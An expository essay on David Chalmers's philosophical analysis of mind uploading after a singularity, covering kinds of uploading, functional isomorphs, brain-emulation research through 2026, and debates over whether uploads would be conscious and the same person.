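# Chalmers on mind uploading: consciousness, personal identity and survival after a singularity

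## The 2010 paper and the question it asks

Mind uploading means transferring the processes of a person's brain to a computer. No one can do this yet. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers asked whether the person would survive it. Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, was then director of the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University. He was known for *The Conscious Mind* (1996), in which he argued against the then-dominant materialist theories of consciousness.

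Most of the article is about the singularity itself, by which Chalmers meant an "intelligence explosion". He took the idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would design even better ones. Chalmers named three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that AI will come within centuries and that AI+ and then AI++ will each follow within decades, unless a "defeater", such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents it.

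Chalmers chose a timescale of centuries out of caution. He estimated the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. By late 2026, a little over halfway through those three decades, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics and writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so his caution now looks excessive.

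For this part of the argument Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious, so he could set that question aside. One of his two arguments that AI will come is that the brain is a machine, we will be able to simulate it closely, and the simulation will behave intelligently. Technically, simulating a brain this way is already uploading. But a behavioural measure is little help to someone deciding whether to be uploaded, because it leaves out whether the upload would be conscious.

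### Where the paper came from

Chalmers had been thinking about intelligence explosions for nearly twenty years. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his answer to the article's critics, he dated this interest to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. The idea felt like his own discovery, but he conceded that he had probably absorbed it from others. He had certainly come across *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec discusses it. He argued for the possibility of an intelligence explosion on Australian television in 1996, and a year later he came across the word "singularity" on the website of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

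An invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 prompted Chalmers to develop the material. The organiser, the Singularity Institute, was independent of the universities, as most discussion of the subject had been until then. David Wood, who was in the audience, reported on the talk the next day in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009). By Wood's account, Chalmers already distinguished the three levels of AI. He also set out several choices for humans once superintelligence exists, and defended uploading among them. In this version, superintelligence would evolve inside a simulated world, and people would then insert enhanced versions of themselves into it. Chalmers also considered whether superintelligent machines might re-create people who had already died, given good enough records.

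When Chalmers put the written version online in 2010, he described himself as still an amateur on these topics. He added, in an announcement (2010) that the blog Integral Options reposted, that he had largely avoided personal identity in the past because it "confuses me too much". This helps to explain why he argues firmly for a position on consciousness, his subject for two decades, but sets out opposing arguments on identity and admits that he has no settled view.

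Chalmers wrote that his aim was to analyze the main themes philosophically and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He did not present the themes as new. He sets out an argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must deny a premise, and everyone can see what follows from denying it.

### How uploading enters

Uploading takes up the last third of the article. Chalmers introduces it when he asks what place people could have in a world that contains AI+ or AI++. He sees four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

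Extinction needs no discussion. In isolation, humans and superintelligent machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one or both groups live in virtual worlds. Chalmers compared this to a cultural and technological isolationism that blinds itself to progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people share a world with the machines as lesser beings. He doubted that this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run far faster than we do, and he thought it might make human lives much less significant. Inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he thought it would be much better to be their peers. The remaining option is integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves.

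Chalmers expected that enhancing the brain with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants would be at best a first stage in matching nonbiological systems. Biological processing is likely to reach a speed limit, and the brain's architecture may well limit thought too. In the long run, to match nonbiological systems, we "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". We might replace the brain part by part, or scan it and load the result into a computer, and then enhance whatever is running there. Chalmers used "uploading" for all such procedures, including some that leave the original brain alive.

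Chalmers's argument gives a reason to upload only to someone who wants to keep up with superintelligent machines. He dismisses the alternatives, isolation and inferiority, in a few sentences, and offers little to change the mind of a reader who would be content as a well-treated inferior. This weakness does not affect the question of survival. Someone with a fatal illness might consider uploading in a world without superintelligence, and would have the same reasons to worry about whether they would survive the procedure.

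### Will I survive?

Chalmers wrote that the key question for anyone considering uploading from a self-interested point of view is "will I survive uploading?" He divided this into two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to have a toothache, but nothing it is like to have the tooth pulled under a general anaesthetic. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but most people assume it doesn't smell anything. The fear is that an upload might be like the alarm, and might remember the original's childhood and tell the original's jokes without experiencing anything. Chalmers thought this would defeat the purpose of uploading. If an upload with no capacity for consciousness were all that remained of him,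 then "arguably I do not exist at all", and any sense in which he did exist would amount to a zombified existence.

Even if the upload is conscious, whether it is the same person is a separate question, because "same" has two meanings. If a friend loses your copy of a novel and buys you another from the same printing, the new book is the same in that every word and the cover match, but it is not the copy you lent. Philosophers call exact likeness *qualitative identity* and being one and the same thing *numerical identity*. Either can occur without the other. A woman of seventy is the same person as the child in her first school photograph, though she is now very different.

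The difference hardly matters for novels. To show that it matters for people, Chalmers imagined a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills the twin, Chalmers survives, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers dies. He might take some consolation from the twin's survival, but from a self-interested point of view this outcome seems much worse than the first. So two beings can share every quality, including their experiences, and still be two separate beings. Evidence that an upload thinks and feels just as the original did would therefore not be enough to show that the original has survived.

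The order of the two questions also matters. If uploads have no experience, one may well conclude that they are not persons at all, in which case the question of identity does not arise. If they do have experience, the question of identity is still entirely open. Years later, in episode *#67* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Chalmers said he was inclined to think an uploaded mind can be conscious. In a way, he was more worried that the upload might be conscious and yet not be him, as if he had created a twin.

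Chalmers acknowledged Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) as a model for his treatment of identity. Parfit wrote about teletransportation rather than uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys a traveller's body and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate, made of new matter, appears elsewhere. Chalmers remarked in a footnote that Parfit's discussion naturally generalises, and that much of his own discussion simply carried out parts of that generalisation.

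Parfit's traveller arrives with an ordinary living brain, so few people would doubt that the person who steps out is conscious, and the puzzle is entirely about identity. But an upload keeps only the brain's functional organisation, in a different material, so Chalmers had to address consciousness before he could use Parfit's reasoning. He later acknowledged two more influences, both stories by philosophers and scientists he knew. He apologised to Daniel Dennett for not citing "Where Am I?" (1978), and described an example about reconstructing Einstein as a homage to Hofstadter's "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" (1981).

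### The symposium and the later texts

In his *Introduction* to the symposium of replies to Chalmers, Uziel Awret (2012) recalled discussing Chalmers's talk with him at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. They agreed that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret, as guest editor, collected enough commentaries to fill two issues, which the journal published in 2012.

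There were 26 contributions by 28 people. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among them. The rest included a neuroscientist, a physicist, an economist, a psychiatrist, a psychologist and two writers. By his reckoning about four of the pieces endorsed wholeheartedly the claim that a singularity is likely, and eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility with sympathy. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholly so. (That makes 25. He did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about zombies and simulated worlds.)

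These figures measure opinion about machines, not uploading. The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, for example, are among the eleven sympathisers but doubt that anyone would survive uploading. Nearly half the contributions, about twelve, deal mainly with whether AI or a singularity will happen.

Eight of the commentaries bear closely on uploading. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky questioned whether it is feasible. In *The Singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers*, Greenfield (2012) offered "reality checks" on the philosophy and stressed how neurons keep adapting to new situations. Three contributors wrote mainly on consciousness. Dennett thought that Chalmers's own arguments should push him towards materialism, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil largely agreed with Chalmers that machines that seem conscious will almost certainly be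 conscious. Brown used simulated worlds to raise problems for Chalmers's account of consciousness.

The remaining three pieces were mainly about personal identity. Corabi and Schneider argued against survival even when the replacement is gradual. The philosopher Barry Dainton held that a person lasts as long as a stream of consciousness, or the potential for one, continues. The psychologist Susan Blackmore took the most radical position in *She Won't Be Me*, describing each conscious self as new and short-lived, so that nobody lasts from one moment to the next in the way we suppose, with or without uploading.

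Chalmers's views on uploading are spread over several texts. The 2010 article has the full argument. The 2012 reply adds a technical section on identity, in which he answers Dainton, Corabi and Schneider and says more about what survival would have to be. *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2014), a chapter in the collection *Intelligence Unbound*, is an excerpt from the 2010 article, with cuts that change how it reads. A newcomer may well choose it because it is short and has uploading in its title.

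The chapter opens after the four options, so it never mentions isolation or inferiority. It also omits the long discussion of whether there are deep facts about survival or only biological, causal and psychological connections that we may value more or less. In 2010 Chalmers drew conclusions about each form of uploading both on the assumption that such facts exist and on the assumption that they do not. The chapter reduces this to a single sentence recommending gradual uploading as the safest method. The 2014 version keeps Chalmers's remark that he is unsure which theory of identity is right, "for reasons I will elaborate later", but leaves out the elaboration.

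## The forms of uploading and the idea of a functional copy

The procedures that count as uploading have little in common except their result, and Chalmers classifies them in two ways. The first is by timing. In gradual uploading, a machine replaces the brain part by part. Instant uploading scans the whole brain and starts the upload immediately, while delayed uploading scans it and starts the upload later. The second classification distinguishes destructive uploading, which destroys the original brain, nondestructive uploading, which leaves it alive, and reconstructive uploading, which works from records of the person.

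"Destructive" and "nondestructive" describe what happens to the brain, while "reconstructive" describes where the information comes from. A clearer description of any procedure would separately state its speed, what happens to the original brain, and where the information comes from.

| Procedure | Speed | Original brain | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing and scanning a frozen brain | Delayed | Destroyed | Preserved brain |
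| Replacing neurons one at a time | Gradual | Destroyed bit by bit | Living brain |
| Scanning from outside the head | Instant or delayed | Kept | Living brain |
| Rebuilding a dead person from recordings and writings | Delayed | Already gone | Records |

A single procedure can fit several of these labels. Gradual uploading is normally also destructive, because replacing every neuron leaves no original brain. Or suppose that a harmless scanner records a woman's brain when she is forty, she dies at eighty, and a company creates an upload from the scan twenty years after her death. This uploading is nondestructive, because the scan did her no harm, but it is also delayed, and it is reconstructive because it relies on a record she left behind. Chalmers remarks that reconstruction from brain scans differs from ordinary uploading mainly in the time that passes, and perhaps in the fact that the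 original person may have lived on in the meantime. The labels alone do not settle whether the person survives, which later sections discuss.

### Slicing, replacing and scanning

Chalmers thought that we can only speculate about which uploading technology will arrive, but he described a few methods to make the discussion concrete. He reported that serial sectioning was widely expected to come first. A technician freezes the brain and analyzes it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect. This information goes into a computer model that also includes an accurate simulation of how neurons behave. If everything works, the result is an emulation of the original brain.

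Neuroscientists already do something close to this with small brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The "accurate simulation" in Chalmers's recipe also needs data from other sources, because electron microscope images contain little information about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one neuron affects another, and a dead brain has no activity to record.

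Nanotransfer, the gradual method, gets around this by studying living neurons. It relies on tiny devices, perhaps robots, that do not exist today. One or more of them would enter the brain and attach to a single neuron. They would learn to simulate its behaviour and map its connections, then replace it once the simulation was good enough. They might leave its receptors and effectors (the parts that take signals in and pass them on) in place and use a radio link to a computer for the processing in between. They would then move to another neuron, and so on until none of the originals was left. Chalmers also allows for silicon circuits where the neurons were, for replacing whole brain areas in one step, and for a process lasting hours or years.

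The same devices could in principle learn from the neurons without replacing them, which would make the method nondestructive. Chalmers's "holy grail", however, is a scanner that works from outside the head. It would resemble functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a common way to watch activity in a living human brain, but with enough detail to record what individual neurons do, along with the synapses where they signal to each other. Most people would presumably prefer such a scanner, since it would leave them alive and unharmed however the upload turned out. In 2010 Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, though imaging was improving fast. Zanichelli and colleagues write that fMRI still cannot pick out single neurons, and that physical limits make it very hard to record every neuron in a mammal's brain by any method.

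### The functional isomorph

Ideally, each of these methods would produce what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph of the brain. In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between the parts of two structures that preserves the relations between those parts. In a perfect upload, every neuron has a counterpart in the computer that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing signals, and the counterparts are connected to one another as the neurons were.

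Suppose a brain has components c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Each component cᵢ has a function fᵢ that takes its present state and the signals that reach it, and gives a new state and an output. A functional isomorph of the brain has components d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, with no restriction on what they are made of. Each dᵢ has the same function fᵢ, once we translate the brain's signals into those the new system uses, and dᵢ sends signals to dⱼ exactly when cᵢ sends signals to cⱼ.

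Chalmers follows a visual signal through such a system. Artificial counterparts of the eyes and optic nerve respond first, followed by those of the lateral geniculate nucleus (a relay station deep in the brain), then the visual cortex and later areas. The system then produces an action like the one the original brain would have produced, using artificial limbs in an ordinary environment or simulated limbs in a virtual one.

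A system can match a person's behaviour quite well without being an isomorph of the person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which needs only to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

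Chalmers extends the definition beyond neurons to non-neural and subneural components "to the extent that these are relevant". Hormones and the glial cells that surround and support neurons are non-neural, while the ion channels in a neuron's membrane are subneural. If a hormone changes how a group of neurons fires, a computer model without the hormone is not an isomorph, however accurately it models the neurons. The model can leave out a molecule that makes no difference to how anything in the brain functions. This makes the definition hard for neuroscience to refute, because any newly discovered part that affects the brain's functioning is added to the list of things to copy, though the list may become very long.

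In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers stressed that in gradual uploading the brain goes from wholly biological to 99 per cent biological and 1 per cent silicon, then to 98 and 2, with no dramatic moment when a computer assembles the data and the upload comes into being. At each stage, the whole system is a functional isomorph of the original.

### If the brain is not computable

Chalmers calls it a substantive claim that functional isomorphs are possible. A computer program can be one only if the behaviour of every relevant component is computable, meaning that some step-by-step procedure gives the right output for any input. His argument that AI will come already relies on the premise that the brain is a machine we can simulate closely. In discussing uploading, however, he assumes that isomorphs are possible so that he can ask whether they would be conscious.

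If the assumption is false and some neurons do something no algorithm can reproduce, then no program is a functional isomorph of a human brain. Chalmers's arguments about isomorphs would then not apply directly to uploads on ordinary computers. Such an upload might still behave much like the original, but we would need some other reason to think it conscious.

Even if an ordinary computer could not simulate the brain, something other than neurons might still perform their functions. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on nonalgorithmic quantum processes, but he accepts that it is a mechanical system. Chalmers replies, in his argument about AI, that we might then build artificial systems that exploit the same processes. The reply also applies to uploading, since replacing neurons with such devices could still produce a functional isomorph, though nobody could store it as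 a file or run it on an ordinary computer. Even this route would fail if the brain depended on something nonmechanical, such as an immaterial soul.

### Neurons that change and copies that are not exact

Greenfield's point about plasticity, the ability of neurons to adapt, is an objection to uploading because a copy of what a neuron does today may be wrong by next month. Chalmers replied that a simulation can include the adaptation too. Greenfield had noted that this would require simulating all the chemical and biochemical machinery that makes adaptation possible. Chalmers agreed, but regarded the extra detail as a difference in degree rather than in kind. He allowed that such a simulation might be unrealistic in the near term, but saw little reason to think it impossible within centuries.

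Chalmers seems to be right in principle, because the function fᵢ already depends on a component's state, which experience can change. But plasticity makes the practical methods harder. A nanotransfer device that monitors a neuron for an hour records how it responded during that hour, but the replacement has to change as the neuron would have over the rest of the person's life. Making such a replacement would probably require information about the chemistry inside the cell as well as the signals passing in and out.

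Plotnitsky suggested that making an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe from the beginning. Chalmers answered that uploading does not require an exact copy, only that the essential components of the cognitive system work approximately as the originals did, to within "something like the range of background noise or other ordinary fluctuations".

Brains are noisy, so a neuron that receives the same stimulus twice may respond slightly differently each time. Coffee or a bad night's sleep affects many neurons, but nobody thinks it turns someone into a different person. An upload that differs from the original by no more than this may not do exactly what the original would have done, but it will do something the original might have done in a similar situation. If the original would have ordered salad but could easily have ordered soup, an upload that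 orders soup does not fall short because of that difference.

This is a looser standard than the one in the 2010 article, where each computational element duplicates its neuron perfectly. It is probably good enough for most purposes, since we survive the noise in our own brains every day. However, while random errors spread over billions of neurons tend to cancel out, errors that all go in the same direction add up, even when each is small enough to pass for noise. An upload with such errors might gradually become more anxious or more forgetful than the original would have been. A test would therefore have to cover the whole system over a long period as well as each part, and Chalmers does not explain how to carry it out. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard criteria for evaluating emulations among the field's main problems.

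Plotnitsky also suggested that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate any time soon. In response, Chalmers relied on his long timescale. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 we will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He was a little sceptical of the suggestion in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation* that emulation may be possible within decades. His argument about superintelligence can accommodate a delay of three centuries, but someone alive today who hopes to upload would need a way of preserving their brain until then.

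### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) questioned whether emulation is as promising as its supporters think. He observed that it appeals partly because it seems to let us reproduce a mind by copying the brain's parts and their connections, without understanding how the mind works. If a connectome were all we needed, the remaining task would be extremely difficult but well defined, and Sandberg has estimated a 50 per cent chance of success by 2064.

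Mandelbaum argues that a connectome is unlikely to be enough because it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how neurons respond. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. Even in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering the connectome, so two brains with the same wiring diagram could be in very different states of mind.

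Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. We might conclude that consciousness depends on the biology itself, in which case an emulation on a computer would not be conscious. Or we might still hold that function is what matters, but place the important functions below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below, a position he calls subneural functionalism. Emulation would still be possible, but the lower the level of those functions, the more information we would have to collect. If an emulation had to reproduce the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks it would be unfeasible even in the medium to far term, and possibly too much for any computer.

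Chalmers's definition of an isomorph already includes subneural parts wherever they are relevant, so he can accept subneural functionalism without changing his position. Mandelbaum's argument does count against the hope that uploading is near, but how strongly depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which his evidence does not settle. His evidence shows that a model of the brain has to include serotonin, but the model might need only the concentration of serotonin in each region and its effect on each type of neuron, which is far less detail than the position of every molecule.

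Mandelbaum also doubts that unconscious uploads would be much use. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing and so have no motive to think or act. He may be right about a system built from a bare wiring diagram, but the argument does not apply to a functional isomorph, which by definition behaves as the original would. It would go on making plans and solving problems whether or not it felt anything.

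### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

The largest complete connectome, by number of neurons, is that of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The fly reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

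Simulations based on connectomes reproduce some of what small brains do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the worm produce basic behaviours and that whole-brain models of the fly correctly predict how circuits for feeding and grooming work. The start-up Eon Systems has linked a fly model to a virtual body, though its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes it as "still very much a work-in-progress". Finer predictions are less reliable. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that, in recordings from the fly's visual system, neurons that shared some connections did not necessarily respond alike.

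Researchers lack almost everything they would need to emulate a human brain. The largest piece that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. Nobody has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and most models still omit neuromodulation. Neuroscientists also don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

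## Biological and functionalist views of what can be conscious

Suppose researchers overcame all these problems and built a functional isomorph of someone's brain. They could check every artificial neuron against the original and still not know whether the upload felt anything. Chalmers thought this question was especially hard because nobody knows why or how brain processes give rise to experience. Neuroscientists are gradually finding the neural correlates of consciousness, the patterns of brain activity that accompany particular experiences, but they largely take it for granted that the people in their experiments are conscious. There is no orthodox theory of why consciousness exists or which systems have it.

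Chalmers thinks the difficulty arises because consciousness seems to be a further fact about a system. If we knew everything about a system's physical structure, we could work out how it functions, what it will do, whether it is alive, and whether it is intelligent in the behavioural sense he used for AI. But it seems we would still not know what it experiences. He illustrates this with the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything about the physical processes behind colour vision, but she does not know what it is like to see red. Similarly, a complete physical description of a mouse does not seem to tell us what it is like to be a mouse, or even whether it is like anything at all.

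We also have no "consciousness meter" that could settle the matter. A scanner can measure blood flow or electrical activity, but we can read these as signs of experience only if we already know which physical processes go with experience. With people, we can start from what they tell us, but an isomorph would tell us the same things whether or not it felt anything.

### What we can know and what there is

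Calling experience a "further fact" can mean that we cannot work out the facts about experience from physical facts alone, which is a claim about knowledge. It can also mean that experience is something over and above the physical, which is a claim about reality. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. For example, an ancient astronomer could follow the evening star for years without realising that it was also the morning star, although both are Venus.

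Many materialists think that experience and brain activity are one thing, which we can know either by studying the brain or by having the experience. Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has never seen red, knows it only by study. Chalmers calls these philosophers type-B materialists and says that most materialists in philosophy hold this view. Type-A materialists, such as Dennett, deny that there is a gap even in our knowledge. They think that if Mary really knew all the physical facts, she would have nothing left to learn about red. Chalmers is a property dualist, who believes that experience involves fundamental properties beyond those that physics describes.

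None of these positions settles which systems are conscious. On the biological theory, only biological systems can be. On the functionalist theory, the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of. If the biological theory is correct, nobody can survive consciously as an upload, whereas if the functionalist theory is correct, uploads can almost certainly be conscious. (Chalmers also mentions panpsychism, roughly the view that everything is conscious, which would make uploads conscious too.)

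Chalmers treats the biological and functionalist theories as accounts of the physical conditions under which consciousness exists in the actual world, not of what consciousness is. Philosophers often use "functionalism" for a stronger claim, that being in pain is the same thing as being in a state with a certain causal role. A property dualist has to reject that claim, but can still hold that, by a law of nature, pain occurs wherever something plays that role. Similarly, an electric current always produces a magnetic field, but the field is distinct from the current.

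The question of which physical conditions consciousness requires is largely independent of the question of what consciousness is. Ned Block of New York University, for example, is a type-B materialist who is sympathetic to the biological theory.

| Philosopher | Do the physical facts leave experience open? | Is experience over and above the physical? | Favoured physical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
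| Dennett | No | No | The right organisation |
| Block | Yes | No | The right biology |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | The right organisation |

Some people Chalmers met were puzzled that a property dualist could be sympathetic to machine consciousness. He answered that it is hard to see why restricting consciousness to creatures with our biology should be more in the spirit of dualism. A dualist could believe in a law that links experience to living cells, but could equally well believe in one that links it to organisation.

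### The parity argument

Chalmers gives a short argument for starting from the assumption that machines can be conscious:

1. We have no idea how a nonbiological system, such as a silicon computer, could be conscious.
2. We have no idea how a system of neurons could be conscious either, and the gap in our understanding is just as wide.
3. We know of no principled difference between biological and nonbiological systems that suggests that only biological systems can be conscious.
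4. So our default attitude should be that both can be.

Many people find it incredible that anything like a circuit board could feel pain. The first two steps address this reaction, because a neuron under a microscope looks no more capable of feeling pain. They also help with Block's 1978 thought experiment, in which the people of China, linked by radio, each act as a neuron and together carry out the functions of a brain. It seems absurd that the nation as a whole could have a headache, but it might seem just as absurd that billions of cells could have one if we did not already know that brains do.

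Our evidence about brains and silicon systems is less evenly balanced than our understanding of them. I know from my own case that a living brain can be conscious, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a silicon system. Chalmers could reply that my brain is both alive and organised in a certain way, so my case does not show which of these matters. This is fair, but it also means that my case does not support functionalism. The argument then depends on the third step and on the choice of default.

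The conclusion of the parity argument is only that nonbiological systems can be conscious, not that any particular upload would be. Chalmers went on to support functionalism with a separate thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one. The parity argument would fail if someone identified a difference between biological and nonbiological systems that matters to consciousness, and several critics have tried.

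### Simulated digestion and simulated sums

The philosopher John Searle compared the mind to digestion. A computer can model the stomach's chemistry in great detail without digesting a pizza, and Searle thought that a model of a brain would likewise fail to produce a mind. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, traces this example to 1990 and lists variants involving simulated water, tornadoes and fire. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci uses photosynthesis as his example. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, quoted in the blog post *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), he said that simulating all its chemical reactions will still not produce any sugar.

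Chalmers's answer relies on organizational invariants, which are properties shared by all systems with the same causal organization. Being a computer is one such property, so a simulated computer really is a computer, whereas being wet is not, so a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add numbers, and that you can play the games on a simulated Atari console.

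The examples of sugar and rain show only that some properties do not carry over to a simulation. Critics who use them still have to show that consciousness is more like sugar than like addition, and functionalists have to show the reverse. If Searle's comparison persuades us, it is probably because we already think of consciousness as something the brain secretes.

Searle also had a more general argument, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book that tells him which symbols to write in response to which. His answers are good, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers replied that a program is like a recipe. A cake can be crumbly even though its recipe is not. Similarly, a program on paper is only a set of symbols,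 but a computer running it is a physical system whose parts act on one another. The reply removes one reason to think that such a system could not be conscious, though we would still need a reason to think that it is.

Pigliucci developed his criticisms in *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Counter-Analysis* (2014), a reply to Chalmers published in *Intelligence Unbound*. He appealed to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who helped found the computational theory of mind but came to think it covers only some mental processes. Pigliucci counted consciousness among the processes it leaves out. He also argued that supporters of the theory misread the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis implies that a computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, but not that everything a brain does is such a procedure.

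John Danaher, a legal scholar who examined the exchange in two articles for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found the appeal to Fodor little more than an appeal to authority. He thought the other point relied on too narrow an idea of computation. Pigliucci is right about the thesis, but Chalmers did not rely on the mistake, since he explicitly assumed that the brain's components are computable.

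### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. A system has a high Φ if its parts affect one another in many ways and cutting it in two would destroy much of that mutual influence. *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019) notes that, under this theory, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical machine, not on the program it runs.

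In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and there is far less feedback than in the brain. According to the theory's supporters, such a machine has almost no consciousness even if it simulates a brain perfectly. The neuroscientist Christof Koch therefore rejects uploading to ordinary computers. According to Last Minute Lecture's *The Future of Consciousness*, a study summary of his argument, the argument depends on the difference between simulating a thing and producing it.

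If the theory is correct, Chalmers's third step is false as a claim about ordinary computers, though not because they aren't biological. A chip whose physical connections matched those of a brain might be fully conscious. The theory would also distinguish between methods that Chalmers groups together as gradual uploading. A person might remain conscious if silicon circuits replaced their neurons in the same places, but might not if the neurons' processing were transferred by radio to a central computer.

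A functionalist can reply that a simulated brain has a real causal structure too. The number that represents one neuron's activity is stored in a physical memory, and changing it changes the numbers that represent other neurons. This influence passes through a shared processor, but it is not obvious why that should make it irrelevant to consciousness. Φ also has strange results. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large but simple grid of logic gates, which does nothing intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted this consequence, but people who find it incredible have a reason to doubt that Φ measures consciousness, and so to doubt what it implies about uploads.

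### What living cells do

Pigliucci also argued by comparing consciousness with life. Life on Earth depends on carbon, and silicon may be the only other element that could form molecules of similar complexity. Neurons, too, have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, so not just any material could replace them. He said that whether silicon neurons would work as well is an entirely empirical question.

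Functionalists can agree with all of this. They hold that any material will do if it can play the right causal role, but perhaps few materials can. Everything on Pigliucci's list is something neurons do, so an isomorph's parts would have to do it too. In his IEET article on Chalmers's side of the debate, Danaher objected that the assumption of a perfect functional copy is "pretty colossal", because we don't know which biological details such a copy needs. This is a reason to be less confident in any particular upload, but our not knowing how to build an isomorph doesn't imply that one would be unconscious.

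In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He distinguishes functionalism in general from computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. In a digital computation, only the order of the steps matters, not how long each takes. In a brain, precise timing may matter, as may electromagnetic fields and chemicals that spread freely between cells.

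One of Seth's examples, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. It passes through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Another example is a 2023 finding that some of a neuron's electrical spikes help protect it from damaging forms of oxygen. These spikes, usually thought of as signals, therefore also help keep the cell alive. Seth concludes that it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are.

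The best functionalist answer is the one Chalmers gave Greenfield about plasticity, that a simulation can include these processes too. A computer can represent time explicitly, as a weather model does, and can track nitric oxide concentrations at least to within the brain's own noise. Seth's evidence suggests that an isomorph would be harder to build, perhaps impossible on an ordinary computer, but not that it would lack experience. Seth acknowledges that his arguments do not disprove computational functionalism. He adds that we learn little about our world by imagining things its laws may forbid, which is a reasonable warning to anyone who would apply Chalmers's conclusion to a real machine.

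Seth also makes an argument from energy, using the idea of *mortal computation*. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that we can move it from one machine to another. This takes energy, because the hardware must keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. A mortal computation relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and ends when that hardware fails. Seth argues that brains use so little energy that any computations they perform are probably mortal.

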